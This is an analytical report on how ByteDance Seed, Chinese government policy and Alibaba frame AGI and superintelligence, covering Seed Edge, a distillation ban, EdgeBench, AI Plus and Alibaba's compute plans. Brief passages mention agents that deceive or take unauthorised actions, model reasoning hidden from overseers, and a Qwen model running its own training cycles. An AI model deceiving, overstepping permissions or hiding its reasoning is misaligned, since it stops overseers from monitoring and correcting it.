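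5. **Scaling.** Larger training runs and longer reasoning had both made models better, and Seed wanted to find what to scale up next.

The fourth direction was the boldest, because nearly all large models depend on the methods it would replace. ByteDance Seed's later programme page, *Seed Edge*, lists four directions but leaves out this one and the fifth. It adds a direction on agents, and its entry on reasoning now includes memory and learning while in use.

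Researchers in Seed Edge have no half-yearly reviews and no OKRs ("objectives and key results", a target-setting system common in technology companies). Zhu said Seed had abolished performance assessment there to protect long-term exploration. The programme page mentions "extended evaluation cycles", so Seed presumably still evaluates the work, but less often.

Seed also allocates compute to each Seed Edge project separately. Otherwise, a researcher with an odd idea would have to compete for chips with the people training the next Doubao model. Seed calls the compute "ample" but gives no amount. DeepSeek gave its researchers similar freedom with its open training cluster.

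ByteDance Seed's *Top Seed Talent Program* describes a scheme that recruits new PhD graduates and student interns for the whole Seed team, not only for Seed Edge. In July 2026 Seed added a fellowship for 100 scientists, who bring the team research problems from fields such as physics and biology.

### How ByteDance's leaders describe the goal

ByteDance says Seed Edge is for "establishing general intelligence", but neither the launch notice nor the programme page defines the term. Lv's *ByteDance Sets Up AGI Research Team, Report Says* describes AGI as AI that aims to mimic the brain's cognitive abilities, but this is the journalist's explanation, not ByteDance's.

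At a company-wide meeting, ByteDance CEO Liang Rubo announced "Scaling New Heights" as the company's keyword for 2026, according to TMTPost's *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI*. He named the Doubao assistant, called Dola abroad, as the peak to climb. He said ByteDance's models were among the best in China, though Doubao still lagged behind the global leaders.

Wu Yonghui, Seed's head of research, told staff that by the end of 2026 Seed should release a world model as good as Google's Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can move through. He also said repeatedly in internal meetings that Seed's results in world models and robotics had fallen short of expectations. *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* (字母榜, 2026) cites unnamed insiders for both remarks.

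Zhang Yiming's views are also known second-hand. In July 2026 he told a Seed meeting that AI development needs "long-termism and delayed gratification", according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*. He was explaining why Seed must not use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a Chinese report in which he says, "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill."

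Some Seed researchers had argued for distillation at least three times since early 2025, most forcefully after Moonshot, a much smaller company, released Kimi K3. They suggested limiting it to open-weights models, which Seed could run on its own servers. Zhang refused that too and allowed Seed to distil only from its own models.

The two reports differ on his motive. The Information reported that he partly wanted to avoid more trouble with Washington over TikTok, while the Chinese report gave TikTok "almost zero" weight. Both relied on anonymous sources. The Chinese report dates the first internal rule against training on GPT's outputs to 2023, which suggests that recent American complaints about distillation can't be the whole explanation.

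Zhu stated the policy publicly in his speech. He said distillation hides whether a team's own work is any good. If Seed's new base model were worse than the previous one, adding several trillion tokens of a rival's outputs could still improve the finished model, and nobody would discover what had gone wrong with the base model. He accepted that falling behind might have serious consequences for ByteDance.

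邓 and 张 describe the speech as the first systematic public account of Seed's route by one of its managers. Zhu compared the current wave of AI to the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries and hoped AGI would cure diseases and reveal new laws of physics. He didn't define AGI or say when it would arrive. He usually called the goal the "upper limit of intelligence" (智能上限), and he ended the speech in English with "Because it is there", the mountaineer George Mallory's reason for climbing Everest.

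His approach was mostly scaling. He cited industry guesses that the leading laboratories train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use, and that at least half of these are synthetic. Making 100 trillion good synthetic tokens might mean generating 1,000 trillion and discarding nine-tenths. ByteDance had therefore chosen to concentrate its resources on Seed rather than invest in other companies that build general-purpose models. He promised that the next model would be much larger. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) had put it at 5 trillion parameters.

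When Seed Edge began, ByteDance had just denied that it would spend more than $12 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. By May 2026 its managers were considering total capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that 邓 and 张 cite.

### Ouro and reasoning without words

邓 and 张 credit a Seed Edge researcher with Ouro, a set of four small open-weights models that Seed released in October 2025. Ouro falls under reasoning, the programme's first research direction.

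A language model normally passes each token through its stack of layers once, but Ouro passes it through the same layers several times. A model with 24 layers that loops four times does as much computation as one with 96 layers, but stores only 24 layers of parameters. Zhu said Seed wanted to save memory and to see whether a model would become more intelligent if it did more of its reasoning internally, before producing any words.

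According to Zhu, the small models confirmed that the method works. But methods that help small models often stop helping at larger sizes. The best evidence that this one scales came nearly a year later, in reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar design.

Zhu also said that Seed was exploring looped models in 2024, before Seed Edge existed. In late 2024 Seed also proposed Hyper-Connections, a way to widen the path that information takes between layers. It made some models learn 1.8 times as fast, and DeepSeek later developed it further for its V4 model. So Seed was doing basic research before Seed Edge, and in Ouro's case Seed Edge protected an idea that Seed was already exploring.

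### EdgeBench and learning on the job

*EdgeBench: Unveiling Scaling Laws of Learning from Real-World Environments*, published in July 2026, is relevant to the search for something new to scale. Seed's researchers asked whether agents improve predictably as they spend longer on a task.

The researchers built 134 tasks, including software projects, scientific problems, mathematical proofs and games. Human experts would need an average of 57 hours per task. An agent works for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time, and it can submit its work to a separate judge that has hidden tests and returns feedback. The researchers gave five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek three attempts at each task. They did not include any of ByteDance's own models.

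On single tasks, progress was erratic, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Averaged over all 134, each model's best score so far followed a smooth curve:

*S* = *M* / (1 + (*h* / *t*)^*b*)

Here *S* is the score after *t* hours, *M* is the limit the score approaches, *h* is the time it takes to reach half of *M*, and *b* sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose *M* is 60, *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1. The agent scores 30 after 2 hours, 45 after 6 and about 51 after 12, so the last six hours add about 6 points, compared with 15 in the four hours before them.

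Fitted to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour run, the curve also predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point out of 100. It still fitted well in 72-hour runs, though the researchers tried only two models and 18 tasks at that length.

The smoothness is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the best score so far can never fall. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well (errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, against 0.390), so the data support an S-shape more strongly than they support this particular formula.

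The researchers also found that agents' learning speed doubled about every three months. They studied models released since September 2025, so the trend covers little more than three doublings.

*EdgeBench* measures how well a finished model uses feedback during a single run. This isn't strictly continual learning, because the model's parameters don't change.

The tasks are long, but the research behind them was not especially slow. Ouro appeared nine months after Seed Edge began, and *EdgeBench* less than 18 months after. Both are serious work on questions that a product team might have skipped. Neither required five years of research, and the programme is too young to have produced a result that did.

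### A programme instead of a founder

Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin explained in interviews why they wanted AGI, and Yang gave a forecast that readers can now compare with events. Most of ByteDance's official statements on AGI before Zhu's speech were lists of research topics and conditions for staff. These are easier to check against published papers than a founder's hopes. But a web page gives no opportunity to ask follow-up questions about jobs or loss of control, and ByteDance can remove a research direction from it without explaining what went wrong.

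The published list of research topics is also a poor guide to ByteDance's priorities. World models were on the Seed Edge list in January 2025, but only a small group at ByteDance worked on them that year, exploring a single route. People close to Seed told KrASIA for its article *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026* that the company had entered the field late because a lead in video generation had seemed more urgent. World models became the first of Seed's four priorities only in 2026, and by September Zhang was reportedly supervising one himself. His decisions, including the one on distillation, determine what Seed does far more than the programme's public description does.

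### The Alignment & Preparedness department

The 2025 launch notice contains no warning about AI. It mentions alignment once, as part of a training process that researchers might replace with something more efficient. Seed did list AI safety among its research areas in job advertisements.

In October 2026 Seed announced a new department, Alignment & Preparedness, and advertised for ten leading researchers to work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose. According to 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026), Seed linked the department directly to AGI and said that AGI's purpose was to serve people, not just to reach a higher level of intelligence. The department will write rules for how models should behave, look for better safety training at every stage, and build ways to detect and block unforeseen dangers. ByteDance says in a job advertisement that it wants agents that deceive less and take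 fewer unauthorised actions.

Seed promised the department long-term investment and resources to match its frontier research. That would be a large commitment if kept, but Seed gave no budget. It also said that safety decides whether a model can be used at scale, which gives ByteDance a commercial reason to fund the work. Seed didn't specify in the announcement which test results would make it delay or withhold a model.

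Zhu didn't mention the department in his speech seven weeks later. He used the "other side" of AI's development to mean the risk that ByteDance would fall behind. He also predicted that models would do more of their thinking internally, where people can't easily read it, and gave this as one reason distillation would become less useful. Less readable thinking would also make it harder for the new department to notice when an agent is planning something it shouldn't.

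## How government policy language shapes what executives say

When ByteDance started Seed Edge in January 2025, the Chinese government had barely mentioned AGI in its national plans. Executives who want state customers, permits or to avoid trouble with officials have a reason to use the government's vocabulary. An executive who talks about "applications" may therefore be using language that officials like rather than describing what the company is trying to build.

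### The official phrases, 2017 to 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. The plan aimed to keep pace with advanced AI worldwide by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world by 2030 (China Justice Observer, 2017). Chan finds one passing reference to AGI in the plan, in a line promoting research on 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 ("data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories"). This line committed the state to supporting some theoretical work, but not to building AGI.

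A Politburo meeting summary from April 2023 included the sentence 要重视通用人工智能发展 ("attach importance to developing" AGI or general-purpose AI). According to Heide, no earlier summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted the idea. The sentence set no budget or deadline, but it signaled to lower officials that they could safely support such work.

State newspapers then explained the term without settling what it meant. The *People's Daily* contrasted it with specialised AI that can do only one task, which Chan takes as a sign that the leadership meant general-purpose AI. But in the passage he quotes, the newspaper also equates the term with 强人工智能 ("strong AI"), which usually means a machine with a human-like mind. The *Economic Daily* definition that Heide quotes includes autonomy and creativity. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*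 translated the phrase as AGI.

Beijing's city government turned the sentence into policy within weeks. In the official English version of its 21 measures, Beijing Municipal Government (2023) promised more compute and training data for the "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" sector. Six of the measures cover the use of "AGI technologies" in fields such as medicine, finance and city management. AGI did not exist in 2023, so the term must mean large models there. Measure 11, by contrast, commits the city to looking for new paths to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and AI that learns through a body. A year later, Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024) cited the 2023 measures but used a new label, "AI+", in its title.

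In April 2025 Xi Jinping led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. In the official Chinese summary, he told officials to 突出应用导向 ("emphasise application") and to seek breakthroughs in basic theory. He also mentioned risks and called for new AI laws, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

The AI Plus programme followed that August. Its Chinese text sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, followed by an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" (智能经济和智能社会) by 2035. The programme leaves out AGI, and these commitments are much firmer than anything the government has said about it. The document does encourage research on various technical paths (State Council, 2025). Gong Ke, who studies AI strategy at Nankai University, said at Davos that the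 omission reflected a greater emphasis on spreading AI, not a failure to understand AGI's importance (transcript in Geopolitechs, *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*).

China's legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan contains the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, which Xinhua, the state news agency, translates as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). But Johanna Costigan, a writer contributing to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), translates 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI". The context favours Xinhua's translation. The plan's next sentence is about developing 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) alongside models for particular industries. Companies were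 already selling general-purpose models, so there would be little point in exploring paths to them.

"Explore" is a weak verb compared with the government's promise, in the same paragraph, to "accelerate breakthroughs" (加快突破) in AI's basic theory and core technology. The government reserves "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) for a list of fields that includes chips and basic software but not AGI. The plan gives AGI no budget, deadline or responsible agency. Costigan notes that the government's annual work report, which went to the legislature at the same time, doesn't mention AGI, and infers that officials regard AGI as a longer-term matter.

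Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That overlooks the 2017 reference, though that was a line about mathematical theory, which is a smaller commitment than an item in a five-year plan. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. Executives had no newer wording of similar weight until Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, which was followed in November by an essay in the Party journal *Qiushi*.

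### Whether Beijing is seeking AGI

Chan, writing a month before the plan, argued that Beijing gives AGI little weight. He thinks officials see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which benefits a country most when it spreads widely. AI Plus resembles the Internet Plus programme of 2015 in this respect. His best evidence is what the government has done:

- **Chips.** It hesitated to let companies import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as they could, because it also wanted to support Chinese chipmakers.
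- **Compute.** It is slowly linking scattered data centres and hasn't taken over those of Alibaba or Tencent.
- **Open models.** It promotes them, although they give foreign rivals the benefit of Chinese research.

This is strong evidence against a crash programme, but weaker evidence against a slow pursuit of AGI. A government that expected AGI in 2040 might also protect its chipmakers now so that they could supply the chips later. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, adds in DigiChina's forum that the plan doesn't prevent companies such as Alibaba from closing their models.

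Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University take the opposite view in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), describing AGI as a state-sponsored goal that China pursues by several routes, only one of which is large language models. They cite Beijing's measure 11 and a March 2024 statement by Wu Zhaohui, vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a former vice-minister of science, that China must 多路径地探索通用人工智能发展 ("explore the development of AGI by multiple paths"). They also reviewed 63 papers, mostly by Chinese authors, and highlighted 24 that address weaknesses of large language models. Researchers everywhere work on those weaknesses, so the papers are poor evidence of a state plan.

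*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) gives more concrete examples. In 2021 a state research institute, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" for the city's industry. A second institute, whose chief scientist is Song-Chun Zhu, is building a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器), a virtual city populated by software agents. It is meant to help officials manage the real city, and its developers hope that AI will learn more from interacting with simulated environments than from a fixed collection of text. In January 2025, China's main funder of basic science included similar simulations in its guide for AGI research.

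The first Wuhan project could be an ordinary industrial service with an ambitious name, since the city's AI computing centre was serving about 300 companies by September 2024. Zhu's simulator is harder to explain that way, because he has a demanding definition of AGI and his institutes have state backing. It shows that public institutions are paying for work they believe could lead to AGI, but not that the national government is in a race, as Hannas and colleagues say it is.

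Much of the disagreement is about how high a priority AGI must be to count as a national goal. The five-year plan suggests that the state supports several kinds of AGI research while spending most of its effort on adoption. Knowing what share of public AI money goes to AGI research would help settle the matter, but neither side gives a figure.

### Company statements before and after

If official phrases shape what executives say, companies' wording should shift after a new phrase appears.

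| Official phrase | Company statement before | Company statement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Emphasise application", April 2025 | Robin Li, July 2024: models are useless without applications | Robin Li, November 2025: he doesn't think about AGI a lot | More sceptical, but he was already arguing for applications |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, February 2024: "some degree of AGI" within three years | Zhang Yutong of Moonshot, January 2026: industry, openness to technology and personal productivity | AGI disappears, but the speaker and setting differ |
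| "Explore development paths" of AGI, March 2026 | Zhang Peng of Zhipu, on a podcast: the aim is to explore what AGI is | Zhipu, July 2026: a programme for "fully self training" models | More ambitious than the official wording |

Robin Li can't have taken his position from Xi's phrase. In November 2023, 17 months before the study session, he complained that companies were wasting resources on foundation models. That position suited Baidu, and official language later came to match it.

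Moonshot is a weaker example of policy influence than it first appears. Zhang Yutong's answer at Davos differed from Yang's talk about AGI at the AGI-Next summit the same month, although the policy was the same for both. Zhang was on a panel about AI Plus with a moderator from a Chinese state broadcaster, while Yang was speaking at an event named after AGI. The audience explains the difference better than the date does. Official wording may still have affected which part of Moonshot's ambition Zhang chose to present.

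Zhang Peng used the verb "explore" (探索) before the government used it in the plan, and High-Flyer had promised in 2023 to explore the essence of AGI. The word is too common in Chinese to show that either side copied the other. Zhipu didn't limit itself to exploring after the plan came out.

Open source is a more promising case of policy shaping what executives say, although Moonshot changed its practice first, probably for commercial reasons. It released K2's weights in July 2025, after DeepSeek's success with open models and a month before AI Plus. Yang had come round to open source by the time of his Zhongguancun Forum speech in March 2026. In that month's work report, the government had promised to support open-source AI communities, as Chorzempa notes, and this support gave Yang a good occasion to talk about the subject.

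The closest match to official language appeared the day after the government released AI Plus. China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) reports that company executives and experts praised AI's role in nurturing "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), a Party slogan that also appears in the programme. But the article paraphrases several people at once, so the reporter may have supplied the slogan.

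Executives have been much slower to repeat what officials say about risk. The Politburo's 2023 sentence ended with 重视防范风险 ("attach importance to preventing risks"), but Liang Wenfeng didn't mention danger from AI in his interview around that time. Of the later statements in the table, Li's and Zhipu's mentioned safeguards, but Zhang Yutong's answer about AI Plus did not. None of the three included a safety budget or specified when the company would withhold a model. If executives were simply repeating official language, they would presumably repeat the warnings too.

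### Meetings, money, licences and caution

Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang invited MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, to a meeting early in 2026, weeks after the company's listing. Chan mentions both meetings but not what anyone said about AGI. Liang had already publicly named AGI as DeepSeek's goal, which evidently didn't prevent his invitation. Founders may also influence officials at such meetings. Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown, notes in DigiChina's forum that the five-year plan promises companies a larger role in national technology decisions. The plan also gives leading firms more freedom to choose technical approaches in state-funded projects.

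State money affects what companies build more directly than what their leaders say. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, says in the same forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. A Chinese product priced at 110 yuan would count as 88 and beat a foreign one at 100. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because large public contracts had come to require this in practice. The rule rewards Zhipu for using those chips whether or not its founders talk about AGI.

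However, local subsidies can affect the labels companies use. Under the 2023 policy, Beijing planned to give the city's large-model teams priority access to subsidised compute, so companies had a reason to describe their work as 通用人工智能. Once the city was promoting "AI+", they had a reason to describe the same models as tools for industry.

Licensing gives the state another kind of leverage. Beijing's 2023 measures offer companies help with security assessments and algorithm registration. Heide says these assessments apply to models that could influence public opinion on a large scale. Draft measures for a district of Beijing would offer up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) to a company that newly registers a generative AI service with the national internet regulator and puts it to good use. That might matter to a small application company but would hardly affect one that spends $10 million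 on a training run. There is no sign that the regulator considers a founder's views on AGI, but any company that needs its approval has a reason not to irritate it.

Executives also have to guess how long official tolerance will last. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, says Chinese regulators often let a new industry grow, then intervene quickly once problems appear. She says such sudden shifts frightened investors and entrepreneurs during the earlier crackdown on technology companies. Costigan thinks AI companies "know the boundaries": they can discuss AGI, but the government has made clear that it shouldn't become China's only approach to AI. Neither names an executive whom officials punished for talking about AGI, but this is weak evidence that executives speak freely, since they may censor themselves without saying so.

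### Two departures from the official wording

Liang said in July 2024 that AGI was DeepSeek's destination and that research came before applications. Xi's instruction to emphasise application came nine months later, so Liang was not defying it. If the leaked transcript is genuine, he was still putting AGI first in May 2026, after both AI Plus and the five-year plan. However, he was speaking privately to investors, so the transcript does not show that he felt free to repeat this in public.

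Liang could find support elsewhere in official language. He had complained that Chinese companies imitated foreign technology instead of inventing their own. At the 2025 study session, Xi called for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and the five-year plan has a chapter on original innovation (原始创新). A founder who puts research first can therefore depart from the official emphasis on applications and still appear patriotic.

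Eddie Wu is the stronger counterexample. He named superintelligence as Alibaba's ultimate goal in a prepared keynote in September 2025, the month after the State Council left even AGI out of AI Plus. Alibaba had been a main target of the earlier crackdown, so he had more reason than most to be careful. But its cloud business helps the government spread AI. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium China, writes in DigiChina's forum that the five-year plan is meant to move more organisations onto public cloud platforms such as Alibaba's. So Wu could promise customers superintelligence while selling them the computing services that officials wanted them to buy.

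## Alibaba's superintelligence roadmap, 2025 to 2026

Eddie Wu told investors in February 2025 that AGI was Alibaba's primary aim. Seven months later, he described superintelligence as the goal beyond AGI. Alibaba's three-year, 380 billion yuan investment plan, also announced in February, didn't depend on reaching AGI, since the same data centres can serve customers who only want a chatbot.

### The three stages

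Wu presented his roadmap on 24 September 2025 at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference. In Geopolitechs' translation of the full text, he divides the path to ASI into three stages.

In the first stage, intelligence emerges as AI learns from humans. The internet had put nearly all human knowledge into digital form, and models trained on it learned to hold a conversation, understand what people wanted and reason through several steps. Wu said this stage had been the main theme of recent years.

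In the second stage, AI acts autonomously to assist humans. It breaks a complex task into parts and uses software or physical devices to complete them. Wu said the industry had reached this stage because models had learned to use tools, but he thought agents still mostly handled short, standardised tasks. To take on longer ones, they would have to write and test their own code, as a team of engineers does.

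In the third stage, AI improves itself and surpasses humans. Wu named two conditions for reaching it. The first is direct access to raw data from the physical world. In his example, a car company is planning next year's model, and its AI has only surveys and other second-hand information. Wu said that if the AI had all the underlying data about the vehicle, it could design a better car than any number of meetings would produce. This seems too optimistic, because data from existing cars won't show whether buyers want a feature that no car has yet.

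Wu also said AI had progressed fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people created these fields and expressed them in text, which gives models access to all the relevant raw data. Liang Wenfeng instead attributed the progress in mathematics and code to a program's ability to check its own answers. If Liang is right, connecting AI to more factories and vehicles will help less than Wu expects wherever good answers are hard to check.

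The second condition is self-learning. Wu said models would build their own training infrastructure, improve their data pipelines and upgrade their architectures, which is recursive self-improvement. He also said every interaction would act as fine-tuning and adjust the model's parameters, which is continual learning, and he treated this and self-improvement as one process.

Wu gave no test for when the second stage ends and didn't say where AGI falls among the three stages. He called better coding a necessary step on the path to AGI, so he evidently thought the industry had entered the second stage without reaching AGI. That November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he called the stages intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI, according to TMTPost's *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (2025). Under these names, an industry in the second stage would already be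 in the AGI stage.

### Why Wu called AGI inevitable

Wu said achieving AGI "now appears inevitable". He said AI had gone from high-school level to PhD level in a few years and had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The number of tokens people used was doubling every two to three months, or growing 16-fold to 64-fold a year. Worldwide AI investment had exceeded $400 billion over the previous year, and he expected it to produce stronger models.

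Only the point about ability is direct evidence of progress towards AGI. Token use can grow because models become cheaper or because more companies try them. Investment pays for more experiments, but they may not succeed. Wu also said that agents couldn't yet handle most long tasks, so they were still some way from the human-level general ability in his definition.

He called AGI only a beginning because he saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. In his view, an AI that can improve itself would surpass that level and could then solve problems that people have not, from diseases and new materials to interstellar travel. He called AGI inevitable but was slightly more cautious about ASI, saying only that AI would move towards it and that the path was becoming clearer. He gave no date for either.

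### Models as operating systems and the cloud as the computer

In the second half of the speech Wu turned to Alibaba's products. He said that large models would replace today's operating systems, and compared the parts of a computer with the parts of an AI system:

| In a personal computer | In Wu's comparison |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Large model |
| Programming language | Ordinary human language |
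| Software | Agents |
| Memory | Context |
| Bus, which connects the components | MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools |
| The computer itself | AI cloud |

Wu thought that models would take over the operating system's role of connecting users, software and hardware, because people would describe what they wanted and the model would create an agent to do it. He expected the number of potential software developers to grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. Each person might eventually have dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock, which would need enormous amounts of compute. He expected perhaps five or six cloud platforms in the world to be able to supply it, and Alibaba intended to be one of them.

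Wu wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of the AI era. Google gives away Android, its phone operating system, and earns money from the services people use on it. Alibaba could similarly publish Qwen's weights and charge customers to run it on Alibaba's cloud. Qwen's models had been downloaded 600 million times by the time of the speech and more than 3 billion times a year later.

If agents can do useful work for companies, they will need compute, so Alibaba can profit even if AI never reaches the third stage, self-improvement, or becomes superintelligent. Wu said that models would run on every kind of device, but also that cloud networks would generate and deliver the vast majority of AI capability. These claims are in some tension. Owners of phones and cars will need to buy less from Alibaba if their devices do more of the work themselves.

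### Machine thinking, from 3% to 1,000 times

Wu spoke at Apsara again on 22 September 2026. In Alibaba's announcement that day, he estimated that machine thinking could grow from less than 3% of human thinking to 1,000 times human thinking. Machines would then do 99.9% of all thinking. Wu chose this figure to match the share of physical work that he said machines already do, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). He expected human thinking to grow too, so machine thinking would have to grow by more than the 33,000-fold that his figures imply.

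Yicai Global quotes him slightly differently, as saying that machines account for less than 3% of *total* thinking and that this share could grow tens of thousands of times. That is impossible, because a 3% share can grow only about 33-fold before it reaches 100%. The version in Alibaba's announcement makes sense because it compares machines with humans.

It is much less clear what Wu was measuring. Alibaba gave no method for the estimate, and the essay *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (2026) ("Alibaba's steam engine era") treats it as a strategic assumption about the size of the market. The essay compares machine thinking to horsepower, which James Watt used to explain to mine owners what his steam engines were worth. But horsepower measures physical work, which anyone can check by weighing a load and timing how fast it rises. Thinking has no comparable unit, and the obvious candidates would give very different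 results:

- **Tokens.** These are easy to count, but a model that writes 1,000 tokens to solve a problem would get credit for ten times as much thinking as one that solves it in 100.
- **Hours of human work replaced.** This would reward useful results, but it can't measure tasks that no person could do.
- **Computation.** Counting operations in chips is possible, but comparing them with a brain requires an estimate of how much computation the brain does, which is very uncertain.

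The estimate of human thinking raises a similar problem, because it could include only paid work or everything that passes through people's minds.

If Wu meant tokens, reaching 1,000 times human thinking would take 33,000-fold growth, or about 15 doublings. He said in 2025 that token use was doubling every two to three months, and at that rate machines would reach that level in two and a half to four years. He gave no date in 2026, and his data centre plans imply much slower growth in the supply of compute.

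Wu said the extra thinking would go toward work nobody does today. He compared AI coding to the electric light of 1882, when Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York. At first, electricity mostly replaced candles and oil lamps, and products like washing machines and air conditioners came later. He argued that a technology can't create a new era if it only replaces existing work, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026). His examples of new work included a million agents studying a rare disease for years, and a Mars spacecraft project divided into tens of millions of tasks. He admitted that the defining products of machine intelligence had not yet appeared.

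The 北京商报 article *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) contrasts the two speeches, with superintelligence as the theme of the first and intelligence as a commodity as the theme of the second. Superintelligence was still a goal in the second speech, but Wu gave it less of his time. 澎湃新闻 reports that he again said the technical path to ASI was becoming clearer, and that he presented the planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters as a step towards it. He named models, chips and the cloud as the three foundations of the machine-intelligence era, with ASI as the aim of the models.

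### More than 20 gigawatts by 2032

Wu aims for Alibaba Cloud to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2025 he had given a vaguer target, that the data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

Goldman Sachs estimated that Alibaba had about 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity in September 2026, according to *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026). Goldman expected the company to add 1 to 2 gigawatts a year, which would fall slightly short of the average of more than 2 that the target requires. It expected Alibaba to build some data centres, develop others with partners and lease the rest, and thought the cost of 200 to 300 billion yuan a year was manageable.

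Reaching the target would increase Alibaba's capacity to between 3.3 and 4 times its current level. Even if every cloud company grew at the same rate, chips and models would have to become about 8,000 to 10,000 times more productive for machine thinking to grow 33,000-fold by 2032. The new Zhenwu V900 chip from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, is three times as powerful as its predecessor, so it would take more than eight improvements of that size. The thousandfold estimate must therefore refer to a later date or depend on very large gains in model efficiency.

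By the end of June 2026, Alibaba had spent 190 billion of the 380 billion yuan it promised in 2025, which was about on schedule. But its capital spending from April to June was 67.7 billion yuan. If all of this counted towards the plan, Alibaba would spend the remaining half in less than nine months at the same rate. Its AI cloud and computing business brought in 48.4 billion yuan in those three months, 45% more than a year earlier, and the group as a whole had a free cash outflow of 44.7 billion yuan.

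Wu defended the spending in August 2026 by saying that every way of making money from AI depends on AI computing centres, and that Alibaba could gain market share quickly only by building them. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”* argues that Alibaba first has to find enough work for 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, or it will have expensive chips losing value in half-empty data centres. The article adds that Microsoft reportedly plans to have 38 gigawatts by 2032, so Alibaba would remain well behind the largest American companies even if it succeeded.

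Wu said that for now customers wanted more compute than Alibaba could supply, and that worldwide shortages of data-centre equipment were limiting its growth. Making its own chips could partly remove that limit. On 19 November 2026 he told analysts that Qwen was already training its next model on T-Head's chips (硬码科技派, 2026, *吴泳铭：平头哥三代GPU加速推进，正成为阿里全栈AI的支撑底座*).

### The Qwen3.8-Max experiment

At the 2026 conference, Alibaba also reported an experiment in the third stage Wu had described a year earlier. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max worked on its own training for more than a month and completed 33 cycles of improvement. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, rose from 40 to 45.

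*为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026), a conference report, describes how the model set up the training process, constructed training data, designed experiments and looked for its own weaknesses, then used the results to decide what to try next. 李 writes that people had "zero participation" in this work. That can only refer to the run itself, since Alibaba's engineers had built the original model and decided to start the experiment.

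The self-improvement run accounts for only part of the five-point increase. In its announcement, Alibaba also credits post-training, as does 李. Post-training is the later stages of training, in which developers improve how a model reasons and follows instructions. Neither Alibaba nor 李 says how many points came from each. To find out, Alibaba would have to give engineers the same model, compute and time, and compare their version with the one Qwen produced by itself.

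Alibaba calls the experiment recursive self-improvement, but its announcement doesn't make clear which version of the model ran each of the 33 cycles. The experiment was recursive if the improved model from one cycle ran the next, since gains could then build on each other. If the original model ran every cycle, it was automating AI research without getting better at it.

Alibaba tested the model on two other kinds of engineering:

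- **Running models faster.** Qwen3.8-Max adapted another Qwen model's software to a T-Head chip it had never seen before. The model could then process 96% more work in the same time.
- **Designing chips.** It worked for over 60 hours on a bus module, a part of a chip that moves data between other parts. It used design tools more than 10,000 times and reduced the module's area by 42% without making it slower.

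These tests matter because Alibaba trains Qwen on its own chips. If a model can improve those chips, and the chips can train a better model, self-improvement could extend to hardware. But a bus module is only a small part of a chip, and manufacturing a new design takes far longer than 60 hours.

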